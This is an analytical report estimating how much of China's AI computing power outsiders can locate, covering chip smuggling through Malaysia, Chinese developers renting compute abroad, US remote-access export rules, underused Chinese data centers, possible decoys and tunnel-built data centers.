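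At the same price per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e. This figure can't simply be added to the known cases, because they may involve the same servers. A mismatch also doesn't always mean smuggling, since countries' records often differ on trade that passes through a third port, and the server category includes machines without AI chips. Still, a gap this large is consistent with the other evidence that Malaysia is an important route.

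Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia have also grown, reaching $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia has been building many data centers, so much of this equipment probably stayed there. But a large legal trade makes it easier to divert a few thousand servers unnoticed.

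### Where smuggled chips end up

None of this evidence shows where in China the chips went. The paper trail normally ends with the company that bought them legally. In the Supermicro case, an intermediary in Southeast Asia placed the orders and brokers moved the servers on to customers in China. Prosecutors say that Sun and an accomplice used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and stuck them on dummy servers, Patel reports. An inspector who checked the labels would have concluded that the chips had never left. Once in China, a server may pass through several sellers, none of whom has to tell Nvidia or the American government about the next buyer. The final owner can't ask Nvidia for repairs without attracting attention, so service records are missing too.

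A few smuggled chips appear in Chinese documents, such as those in the Blackwell rack that a Shanghai company pledged as collateral for a loan. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, often as one item in a much larger contract (C4ADS, 2026). Public buyers have to publish their purchases, but 56 chips is a tiny fraction of the trade.

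The known sales suggest that many smuggled chips are dispersed. Sellers told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. C4ADS traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $270,000 each on average, enough to buy roughly ten H100s. If most of the trade looks like this, the chips are in hundreds of small clusters at companies, universities and minor cloud providers. Such clusters are very hard to find and nearly useless for frontier training.

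But reporters who approach shops and online sellers will mostly meet people who sell small lots. A leading AI developer would more likely arrange its own supply. Epoch AI assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips arrive this way, or some 120,000 H100e, which is more than its estimate for Horinger. A company could also combine many small orders, or buy most of what one large smuggling ring delivers. The Supermicro case shows that a single ring could supply enough chips for a serious training cluster, but public accounts don't name the Chinese customers.

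### How much compute is unlocated

Unlocated compute is the national total minus the compute at sites that outsiders have found. These chips must exist, but no public source ties them to a site. The calculation has to exclude computing rented abroad, because those chips aren't in China, and it should use figures for the same date. The end of 2025 is the best choice, since most of the national estimates stop there.

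Adding Epoch AI's larger figure for smuggling to Zakaria's figures for legal imports and domestic production implies that China had about 2.0 million H100e. If the errors in the three figures are independent, the range is roughly 1.5 to 3.0 million.

At that date, only the first of Horinger's buildings was running, with 19,000 H100e. VNET's campus in Ulanqab (123,000) and half of Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei (about 16,000) were also running, which brought the total to about 158,000 H100e. Huawei's campus in Wuhu may have had up to about 100,000 more. If the Ulanqab campus has H20s instead of Huawei chips, its figure falls to 42,000 and the total without Wuhu falls to under 80,000.

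Other surveys name smaller sites. Strider and SCSP listed 106 operating centers in 2025. These could add up to 350,000 H100e, or half that if the published figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, but some may overlap with the campuses above.

| End of 2025, in H100e | Least unlocated | Middle | Most unlocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute in China | 1.5 million | 2.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Large campuses estimated from images | 260,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 |
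| Other named centers | 350,000 | 175,000 | 0 |
| Unlocated | 0.9 million | 1.6 million | 2.9 million |

Public sources probably don't show where about 80% of the AI compute in China is, and the share could be anywhere from 60% to 97%. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in. Finding another campus the size of Horinger would lower the middle estimate by only about 5%. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's older list of clusters as lower bounds.

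The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e during 2026, whereas Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have gained only about 78,000. By December 2026 the unlocated compute inside China was probably above two million H100e, although some of the new chips have not been installed yet.

### Unlocated chips and frontier training

Most unlocated chips are probably in ordinary data centers that no researcher has studied. The data centers' owners, landlords, local governments and electricity suppliers know what is in them. Some are probably in SemiAnalysis's commercial database, and many must appear in satellite images that nobody has examined.

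The national total includes some chips that hadn't been installed yet. If Huawei's customers take about four months to install a chip, as Cottier and Bye assume, around a third of the 800,000 chips Huawei made in 2025 were still in boxes or unfinished data centers at the end of the year. That could be up to 200,000 H100e. The total also includes A100s that Chinese companies bought as early as 2020, and ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have failed.

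Much of the rest would be poorly suited to frontier training. Of the two million H100e, about 245,000 are H20s and a similar AMD chip, and another 200,000 come from China's smaller chipmakers. Huawei's chips can train large models, but developers generally prefer Nvidia's. The Nvidia chips best suited to training total nearly 900,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips makes up three-quarters of that, and many of those chips are probably scattered in small lots.

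Training also needs far fewer chips than China has. ChinaTalk puts the whole training pool at 128,000 H100e, including video, image and self-driving models as well as the leading language models. The figure is based on DeepSeek's V3, a late-2024 model, so it's probably too low for today's larger runs. Even if the true figure were three times as high, training would need less than a quarter of the middle estimate of unlocated compute.

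Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 1,900 chips running for two months. At the H100's power consumption, those chips would draw less than 3 megawatts. Frontier runs in 2026 are much larger, but even one with twenty times as many chips would use only about 2% of China's AI compute.

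## Chinese computing in Southeast Asia and rented foreign clouds

Some Chinese frontier training happens outside China, so a rival that photographs only sites in China would miss it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. ChinaTalk's median estimate of all the chips Chinese companies use remotely is 1.03 million H100e, about half of what China has at home. The chips abroad tend to be better for training. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, without an American licence, while buyers in China had to rely on smugglers.

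### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for a Chinese company to build its own data center abroad. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) reports that the big Chinese cloud companies plan to do this across Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, largely because they expect growth from foreign customers. American chips are difficult to obtain for these data centers because, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced ones to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. It also states that legitimate data center operators may keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

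A Chinese company can instead lease a hall in someone else's building and install its own servers. The landlord supplies the space, power and cooling. It knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the hall uses, but it has little reason to ask what the servers are computing. Any advanced American chips the tenant buys for the hall need a licence, as they would in its own building.

To get around that requirement, a Chinese company can sign a contract with a local company that buys the chips, then use them over the internet without ever owning them. Carnegie says customers in China have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned computing this way, under contracts of five to seven years. The arrangement was legal when Carnegie wrote in May 2026.

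The last option is to rent from a Western cloud provider such as Oracle, by the hour or for longer. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing through a cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that export controls barred anyone from selling to it.

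| Arrangement | Who knows the location | Who knows the user | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data center abroad | The Chinese company, local planners, the electricity supplier | The Chinese company | Building is legal; advanced American chips need a licence |
| Leased hall | The landlord and the tenant | The tenant; the landlord knows only who signed the lease | Leasing is legal; chips that the tenant buys need a licence |
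| Local company buys the chips | That company, its landlord, often the chip supplier | The local company | New chips need a licence above about 760 H100s' worth of computing; existing services have 90 days to get one |
| Western cloud | The cloud provider | The provider knows the account holder, who may be acting for someone else | Same rule for data centers abroad; it seems not to cover those in the United States |

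Deals often combine these arrangements. A local company may buy the chips, put them in a leased data hall and sell the computing power to a Chinese customer. The landlord may not know the customer exists.

### What the November rule changed

The rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for the chips but doesn't forbid renting. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the bureau will consider each application case by case. If a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must also apply for a licence.

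The threshold of about 760 H100s, or 300 B200s, is far below what frontier training needs. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds up the computing in "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share work as a unit, so a developer could not stay under the limit by splitting its work among linked buildings. Small, separate sites could still escape the rule, but they would be of little use for one large training run, though fine for answering chatbot users.

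The rule's exemption for recommender systems, the software that picks videos on a social network or products in an online shop, may be a larger loophole. ByteDance and Alibaba both run enormous recommender systems, and some of the same chips can train language models. If a tenant claimed the exemption, the operator would have to find out what the tenant was using the chips for, and keep checking.

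Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. After that, those without one "face future export restrictions", which threaten an operator's future chip shipments but not the chips it has already installed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable. So in December 2026, large clusters abroad may well still be serving Chinese developers, apparently lawfully.

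The rule doesn't seem to cover chips inside the United States, because it governs exports and transfers within foreign countries. Congress has considered a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under export control law. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, summarises the bill's definition of remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where this poses a serious national security risk. That appears to cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia.

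The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version, U.S. Congress' *S. 3519* (2025), the month before. Both went to the Senate Banking Committee. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported passage only by the House. For now, then, the measure that matters is the Commerce rule, which a government can withdraw more easily than a law.

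### How much computing Chinese companies use abroad

Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that China's internet giants lease abroad to double to nearly 4 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029. That implies about 2 gigawatts today, compared with over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China. These estimates of leased capacity exclude the hundreds of thousands of chips that Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

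Two gigawatts of IT power could run about 1.4 million H100s, or B200s equivalent to 2.4 million H100s. Even 1.4 million is well above ChinaTalk's median for all Chinese computing abroad, including cloud rental. Much of the leased space therefore probably holds ordinary servers or is still empty. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites industry sources who say that Malaysian data centers also run social media and e-commerce applications.

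Malaysian planning figures are even less reliable as a guide to computing. The country has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, which would nearly equal China's whole industry. But only 55 were operating in November, and Everlyn and colleagues put the total for all of Asia and the Pacific outside China at about 15 gigawatts. A former project manager based in Shanghai told Mustaffa how the numbers get inflated. Operators sign electricity contracts early to lock in a price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. They do this because the profit could outweigh the penalty for not using the power. The manager thought up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen" under the new rule. Everlyn and colleagues published their 4-gigawatt forecast two months before the rule, so it may now be too high.

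King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, took a different approach and tried to put limits on the amount of American computing that Chinese companies could be renting. The range runs from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. For the upper limit, King started with all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had supplied and removed those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

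| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove chips that American frontier developers use | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's other, less well documented customers | 9 million |

The range is so wide because its two ends measure different things. The lower limit, 670,000, includes only particular rentals that journalists have reported. The upper limit, nine million, is roughly everything on the rental market, and Chinese companies would reach it only if no other customer in the world rented anything. No public data gives a figure for what Chinese companies actually rent, because sales records show who bought a chip but not who rents it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which describes the ownership data that King used, makes the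 same point about American developers such as OpenAI, which gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave but does not necessarily rent everything those companies own.

The cloud providers could settle the question, since they know whom they bill. As far as King is aware, they don't share the figure with the public or even with the American government.

King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. That is within ChinaTalk's 90% confidence interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million, though close to the bottom. Reporters must have missed some deals, which would make the figure too low. But King describes Chinese companies as renting, or being about to rent, a lot of computing in Malaysia, so the lower limit may include machines that were not yet running in May.

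A figure of 670,000 would be about eight times the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus and almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. King suggests that rental could already be raising China's AI compute by over 60%, which implies a domestic total of only about 1.1 million H100e. Other evidence supports a total of two million, which would make the increase about a third.

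### The documented cases

Alibaba is the developer that public reporting comes closest to linking to frontier training in a specific foreign building. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The data center belonged to YTL, a Malaysian group, and Malaysia's company register lists Megaspeed of Singapore as Speedmatrix's parent. Foreign researchers can still check such ownership links in Malaysia, but many have lost access to the equivalent records in China.

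Carnegie says that Alibaba has trained its latest models in Southeast Asia but names no site. The two reports together don't establish that Alibaba trained them at the YTL building, because Alibaba also rents out computing and runs online shops abroad, and it may have had chips at several other Southeast Asian sites. If it did train them there, Johor would be a stronger candidate for frontier training than Horinger or Zhangbei, where the evidence about use is much thinner.

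Megaspeed provided computing to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites and could not account for another 50,000. If the 86,000 were H100s or better, they alone gave Megaspeed at least as much computing in Southeast Asia as Huawei has at Horinger. How much of that computing was used for training is not public.

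Tencent's case has the clearest numbers. Carnegie reports that in December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s. They provide about 37,500 H100e, nearly half of Horinger's computing, and would need only about 31 megawatts, less than a fifth of Horinger's power. The cluster could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about three days if it ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's own chips did. So the contract gave Tencent access to enough computing for serious training, though Tencent may have used the chips to serve models instead, which B200s also do very well.

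ByteDance's largest known arrangement is with Oracle, an American company. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's biggest customer, and the companies' largest joint cluster is in Southeast Asia. Oracle presumably knows the cluster's exact address and how many chips ByteDance has reserved there. Carnegie's statement about training also covers ByteDance, but it doesn't link the training to Oracle.

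Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. They may not have obtained it, and an organisation that wants a few dozen chips for research is not comparable to a developer that wants 15,000.

Of these cases, only the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance explicitly involve training leading models. They identify the companies and the region, while the reports that identify a building or a supplier give much less information about what the chips were used for. The same gap exists inside China, but abroad the people who could supply the missing information often work for companies that depend on American suppliers.

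### What the United States can see and cut off

A cloud provider has much better evidence about its customers than a satellite can provide. Without reading a customer's data, it can detect that the customer has run 10,000 connected chips at full power for two months, which looks nothing like answering chatbot queries. It can also close the account. A change in the law would probably be enough to make an American provider do both.

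IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June and which would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to. The November rule goes further by requiring data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), American companies are exempt from the new licence for Malaysia and four other countries only if monthly reports are filed. By the spring of 2027 the Commerce Department could have a fairly good list of foreign data centers with large Chinese customers, at least for operators that apply for licences honestly. This information need not become public, so outside researchers may know no more than they do today.

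The US government has less control when a local company owns the chips. It can't switch them off, but it can threaten the company's future supplies and press the country where it operates. This worked quickly in Malaysia, which had a lot to lose, having approved nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. On November 18 the trade minister said data center operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Six days later, after the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies, the ministry said Malaysia's investment authority would advise every operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

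Advice to operators is weaker than an order, and it doesn't show what happened to the chips. Speedmatrix could have sold them to someone else, or another company could take over the hall and the customer. The blacklist also shows how hard it is to keep track of such companies. It lists PT Megaspeed International, one of the seven companies, as being in Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry replied that the company was not registered or operating there. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

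The United States has also been slow to use the control it has. The Commerce Department didn't blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, although its investigation began in 2024. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused the department of acting late, and that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule. A plan to stop a Chinese training run by closing an account therefore depends on knowing which account to close and on a president being willing to damage relations with China.

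Physical attack would be a far worse option abroad than cutting off access. The data centers are in countries that are not parties to the rivalry, and Japan is an ally. A Johor data center may have a Chinese developer in one hall and an online shop or an American company in the next, sharing the same power and cooling. Damage to the cooling plant could affect all of them, while closing the developer's account would affect only that developer.

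American policy may also be reducing how much Chinese computing Washington can observe. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. If this continues, they will train more of their models on weaker chips, which is the purpose of the export controls. But the training will take place in Chinese data centers, whose owners don't answer inquiries from the US government.

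A plan President Trump announced in November to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas could have a similar effect. According to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026), the details are still unsettled, and the Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that about 10% of the country's planned capacity could be affected. The November licensing rule favours American operators in Malaysia by exempting them from the new country licence, but this plan would discourage them from building there. If some stayed away, more of the market would go to local companies, and the United States knows less about those companies' customers.

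## Idle, half-empty and mixed-use data centers

Many data centers in China were partly empty while Chinese developers were renting chips in Malaysia. This makes frontier training harder to locate, because a building with few chips can look much like a full one from outside. Press reports since 2024 have described a glut, often citing a single percentage, but the percentages measure different things.

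### What the figures measure

"Utilisation" has at least five meanings in the Chinese industry, according to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. It can mean the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of that equipment that is switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much useful training a cluster completes after delays and breakdowns, or how much of its computing earns money. A data center could have equipment in 90% of its racks but use only 20% of its chips' capacity.

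The early figures come from The Star's *Tech war* (2024), an MIT Technology Review investigation summarised in AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), and a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). Most of the recent figures come from two articles on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *警惕算力泡沫* (July 2026) and *全国500座智算中心* (September 2026).

| Figure | What it covers | What it measures | Source |
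|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% in use (2024) | Privately held servers | How busy the ordinary processors are | The Star |
| Up to 80% unused (early 2025) | Newly built computing resources | Not stated | AIwire |
| 20–30% in use (mid-2025) | Data centers, many backed by local governments | Not stated | Malay Mail |
| 36.8% in use (2025) | AI computing on offer in China | Chip-hours used, as a share of chip-hours supplied | Huxiu, September |
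| About 30% in use (2026) | AI computing centers | Average use of computing capacity, method not stated | Huxiu, September |
| Under 30% in use (2026) | AI computing centers | Chips' actual output, as a share of their rated output | Huxiu, July |
| About 60% full (2025) | Sinnet, a listed data center company | Racks filled | Huxiu, July |
| Under 20% full (2026) | One new hall in western China, built for 100,000 chips | Racks filled | Huxiu, September |
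| 90–95% in use (2025) | Paratera, a company that rents out computing | Use of computing capacity | Huxiu, July |

Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, got the figure of under 30% for chip output by multiplying two factors. Chips are on average only half loaded (0.5), and they work at about 60% of the speed they should (0.6). So about half the capacity is idle, not 70%, and the rest of the loss is inefficiency. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, found that even good training clusters reach only 40–50% of their chips' theoretical output (*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, 2025). A cluster that trained a frontier model day and night could therefore look half idle on a measure like Zhang's.

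The 36.8% also comes from CAICT, and it means that users consumed 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied in 2025. A chip running all year provides 8,760 hours, so about 430,000 chips could supply that total. Yet CAICT's 2025 report cites an estimate that China's AI chip market exceeded 2.7 million chips in 2024. The 36.8% evidently leaves out most of the country's chips, probably including those that ByteDance and Alibaba keep for their own use.

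The most widespread claim is that 80% of Chinese data centers are idle, which a JPMorgan report helped spread by repeating it. Guancha objects that the claim lumps AI centers together with ordinary ones. The claim is also hard to reconcile with electricity use. China's computing facilities consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Xinhua's *报告显示：我国算力全链条绿色化成效初显* (2026), or 19 gigawatts on average. SemiAnalysis counts a little over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity. If 80% of that had been empty, the industry would have drawn perhaps 6 gigawatts, including cooling. The official total may include small server rooms that SemiAnalysis doesn't count, but these are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

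### Why so much capacity is unused

Local officials can benefit from a data center even if nobody uses it. Huxiu's September article explains that their superiors assess them on investment, racks, petaflops and progress against the plan. The company running the center, by contrast, cares about chip-hours sold and the cost of producing each answer.

Subsidies add to the incentive. Hunan province pays 10% of the equipment and software costs of AI centers above 50 petaflops, up to 20 million yuan. Regions with more wind and solar power than their grids can absorb also want large electricity customers, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that China's largest data center clusters are in the regions that waste the most renewable power. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports that infrastructure spending and incentives for data center builders have contributed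 to Guizhou's debt burden, one of the highest in China.

Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in these data centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager at a server company said that investors and local governments built without checking demand because they expected the government and state companies to become customers. Cancellations also rose, from 11 projects in 2023 to more than 100 in the following 18 months.

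Many of the centers were also poorly suited to the customers who did exist. Remote western sites lacked fibre-optic cables, skilled staff and local demand, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Tencent Cloud says that losing one data packet in a thousand on the network inside a center can halve the efficiency of a large training cluster. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) notes that moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can require rewriting a lot of code. A center that bought the wrong chips may therefore be unable to attract customers even at a low price.

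### How a glut and a shortage can coexist

Everlyn and colleagues argue that China has high data center vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. They trace this to the industry's "retail-first" history, in which Chinese data centers rented small amounts of space to many customers. American builders, by contrast, have for years built huge campuses for a few giant tenants. China was left with too many buildings that AI developers don't want, because a hall designed for ordinary servers usually can't supply enough power and cooling to each rack for modern AI chips.

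Other sources describe the same split. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced computing is scarce while some weaker chips are underused. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, from November 2026, a Shanghai data center executive said, "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." The executive said that demand has daily peaks and that places with cheap power often lack customers. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost no chips in its cloud servers are idle. Alibaba sells computing and has reason to advertise strong demand, but its heavy spending on new capacity suggests it believes the demand is real.

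The centers' size explains much of the contradiction. CAICT says pretraining a large general model requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while a center of around 100 petaflops, or about 100 H100s, is enough to adapt or serve smaller models. Five hundred such centers would hold 50,000 H100e, about 2% of China's AI computing, and a developer still couldn't join them into one good training cluster. Hundreds of idle centers can therefore amount to very little idle compute. China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's August report, compared with more than 500 AI computing centers in use by mid-2026.

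Some new buildings are also empty because chips are scarce. Huxiu's September article estimates that Chinese factories can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Construction can expand faster than chip production, so a finished hall may have no servers for many months.

### Does the 2025 picture still hold?

Many small centers backed by local governments are still underused. The 2026 estimates of about 30% utilization are close to what Reuters' sources said a year earlier, and local building continues. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that Shatian, a small town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island. Some local centers are well used, though. Ningbo's, for example, has been over 80% used since it opened in 2023, but that figure comes from a CAICT collection of success stories.

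But the 2025 reports are a poor guide to China's AI compute as a whole, because most of it was added later. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives official AI computing capacity as 788 exaflops in June 2025 and 2,592 in September 2026. If both figures use the same definition, about 70% of the September 2026 capacity was added after June 2025. Some of this new capacity may also be idle, but the 2025 reports can't show how much.

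The government has been trying to fill the empty centers. In 2025 the state planning agency began a nationwide review, barred local governments from small computing projects, and planned to require new projects to have a buyer and a minimum level of use. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports a target of having at least 60% of data centers in use by the end of the year.

The industry ministry also worked with the three state telecom companies on a national cloud that would sell surplus computing, with standard connections between public centers by 2028. This is difficult because the centers use different chips, and a customer's program may not run on the ones that are free. A national monitoring and scheduling platform now covers about 70% of the country's AI computing, according to Huxiu's July article, but sales through local platforms have been small. A platform in Wuxi had gathered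 3,555 petaflops from 20 centers but sold only 24 million yuan of computing to 17 companies by the time CAICT described it in 2025.

### What idle buildings do to a search

The western hall in the table, built for 100,000 chips but less than 20% full, can mislead a search. If it was designed for Huawei 910Cs, it would hold 76,000 H100e when full, nearly as much as Horinger, but it now holds under 15,000. Its power supply and cooling may be much the same as if it were full. Local publicity can add to the confusion. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened a 15,000-petaflop center that officials say is designed for training next-generation AI models. That description would put the center on any list of candidate sites, but it doesn't show that a leading developer uses it.

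A hypothetical example shows how quickly false alarms build up. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a country has 100 large campuses, and 10 of them host frontier training. An analyst uses outside signs such as size, dense cooling and a new substation. The signs flag 90% of the training campuses and 20% of the others:

- 90% of the 10 training campuses is 9 correct flags.
- 20% of the 90 other campuses is 18 false alarms.
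- The analyst has 27 flagged campuses, and only 9 of them, or one in three, host frontier training.

Most of the flagged campuses do not host frontier training, even though the signs seem quite accurate. Only 10 of the 100 campuses host it, so the false flags among the other 90 outnumber the correct ones. If only 3 of the 100 hosted it, fewer than one flag in eight would be right.

Evidence of heat or power use would help by removing the empty buildings. Suppose that 12 of the 18 false alarms are mostly empty, and the other 6 are busy serving users. The analyst could then do one of the following:

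| Evidence | Training campuses still flagged | Other campuses still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside signs only | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Perfect evidence of power use, which removes all 12 empty campuses | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Imperfect evidence, which removes 10 empty campuses and 1 training campus | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| The same, plus months of power readings that rule out 4 of the 6 busy campuses | 8 | 4 | 67% |

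Even perfect evidence of power use leaves six false alarms, because serving users produces heat too. Telling busy campuses apart requires readings over time. Demand from users rises and falls with the time of day, while a long training run tends to draw power more steadily. This difference isn't very reliable in China. CAICT describes centers that use the same chips for both jobs and shift work to quiet hours. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* also reports on pilot projects showing that less urgent computing could be moved to times when renewable power is plentiful. A training run scheduled this way could draw power irregularly.

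Real training campuses can also fail the test. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assumed that training chips run for only four months a year. If they were idle the rest of the year, a single heat reading would have a one-in-three chance of detecting a training run. A developer might also train in one building of an otherwise empty campus, which would make the whole campus seem underused. Heat evidence for each building would be much more useful than one total for the site.

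### Accidental confusion and deliberate decoys

A decoy is a site equipped or operated to make a rival believe that important computing happens there. The reporting on idle centers contains no evidence of decoys. Reporters attribute the idleness to commercial and political causes, such as bad forecasts, subsidies, unsuitable chips and officials chasing targets. Beijing is also trying to cut the number of empty centers, which it probably wouldn't do if it wanted them as cover. But the reporters were investigating wasted money and had little reason to look for deception, so the absence of decoys from their reports is weak evidence that none exist.

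A decoy data center could be convincing without AI chips. Engineers test new data centers with load banks, large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as servers would. At Ulanqab's electricity price, running 100 megawatts of them all year would cost about 290 million yuan ($43 million), under 1% of the reported price of DeepSeek's chip order. This would defeat the heat and power tests in the example above, though the operator would still need a believable building and enough electricity. China's accidental surplus of data centers already creates much of the same confusion at no extra cost, at least for a rival who can't measure heat or power.

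## Underground and hardened data centers

A developer who wanted to hide a training run, or protect it from attack, could put the chips inside a mountain or under the sea. Chinese companies have built data centers in both places, mostly to save on cooling. Outsiders know about them because the owners advertised them. These sites show what Chinese builders can do, but they are weak evidence about what secret sites might exist.

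### The known sites

| Site | Size | Stated purpose | AI chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Gui'an (tunnels) | Over 30,000 m²; room for about 50,000 servers | Safe data storage, cheap cooling | Unknown | Good on the building, poor on its current contents |
| Foxconn, Guiyang (tunnel) | About 6,000 servers | Cheap cooling | Unknown, but the site is too small for many | Company statements from 2014 to 2017 |
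| Huawei, Gui'an (caves) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A plan reported in 2018, with an unclear outcome |
| Highlander, Hainan (undersea) | Two commercial modules of about 400 servers each | Cheap cooling | Perhaps 675 H100e | Company figures, mostly through state media |
| HiCloud, Shanghai (partly submerged) | 2.3 MW running, 24 MW planned | Cheap cooling, wind power | At most about 1,600 H100s' worth | Several sources agree on the 2.3 MW |

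The largest site is Tencent's, in Gui'an, a development zone in the southwestern province of Guizhou. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the whole data center covers 470,000 square metres and can hold 300,000 servers, a sixth of them in five tunnels. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* describes a mix of natural caves and new excavation inside a hill 100 metres high. When trial operation began in May 2018, Tencent said it would keep its most valuable data there, according to TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018).

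Tencent's Guizhou tunnels offer real protection. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* cites a state television report that the gates meet China's highest standards for air-raid shelters. The contractor for the power and cooling systems also advertises the site's concealment (Vertiv's *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*). But Tencent did not keep the project secret. It first publicised it as an April Fool's joke about an AI goose farm, and state television broadcast footage of the construction.

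It is unclear what the tunnels hold now. Guiyang Daily (2025) still listed them that June as China's first cavern data center, but didn't describe the equipment. Two months later it reported that Gui'an's 26 large data centers together had over 90 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or roughly 90,000 H100e, almost all of it for AI. It didn't break down the total by site.

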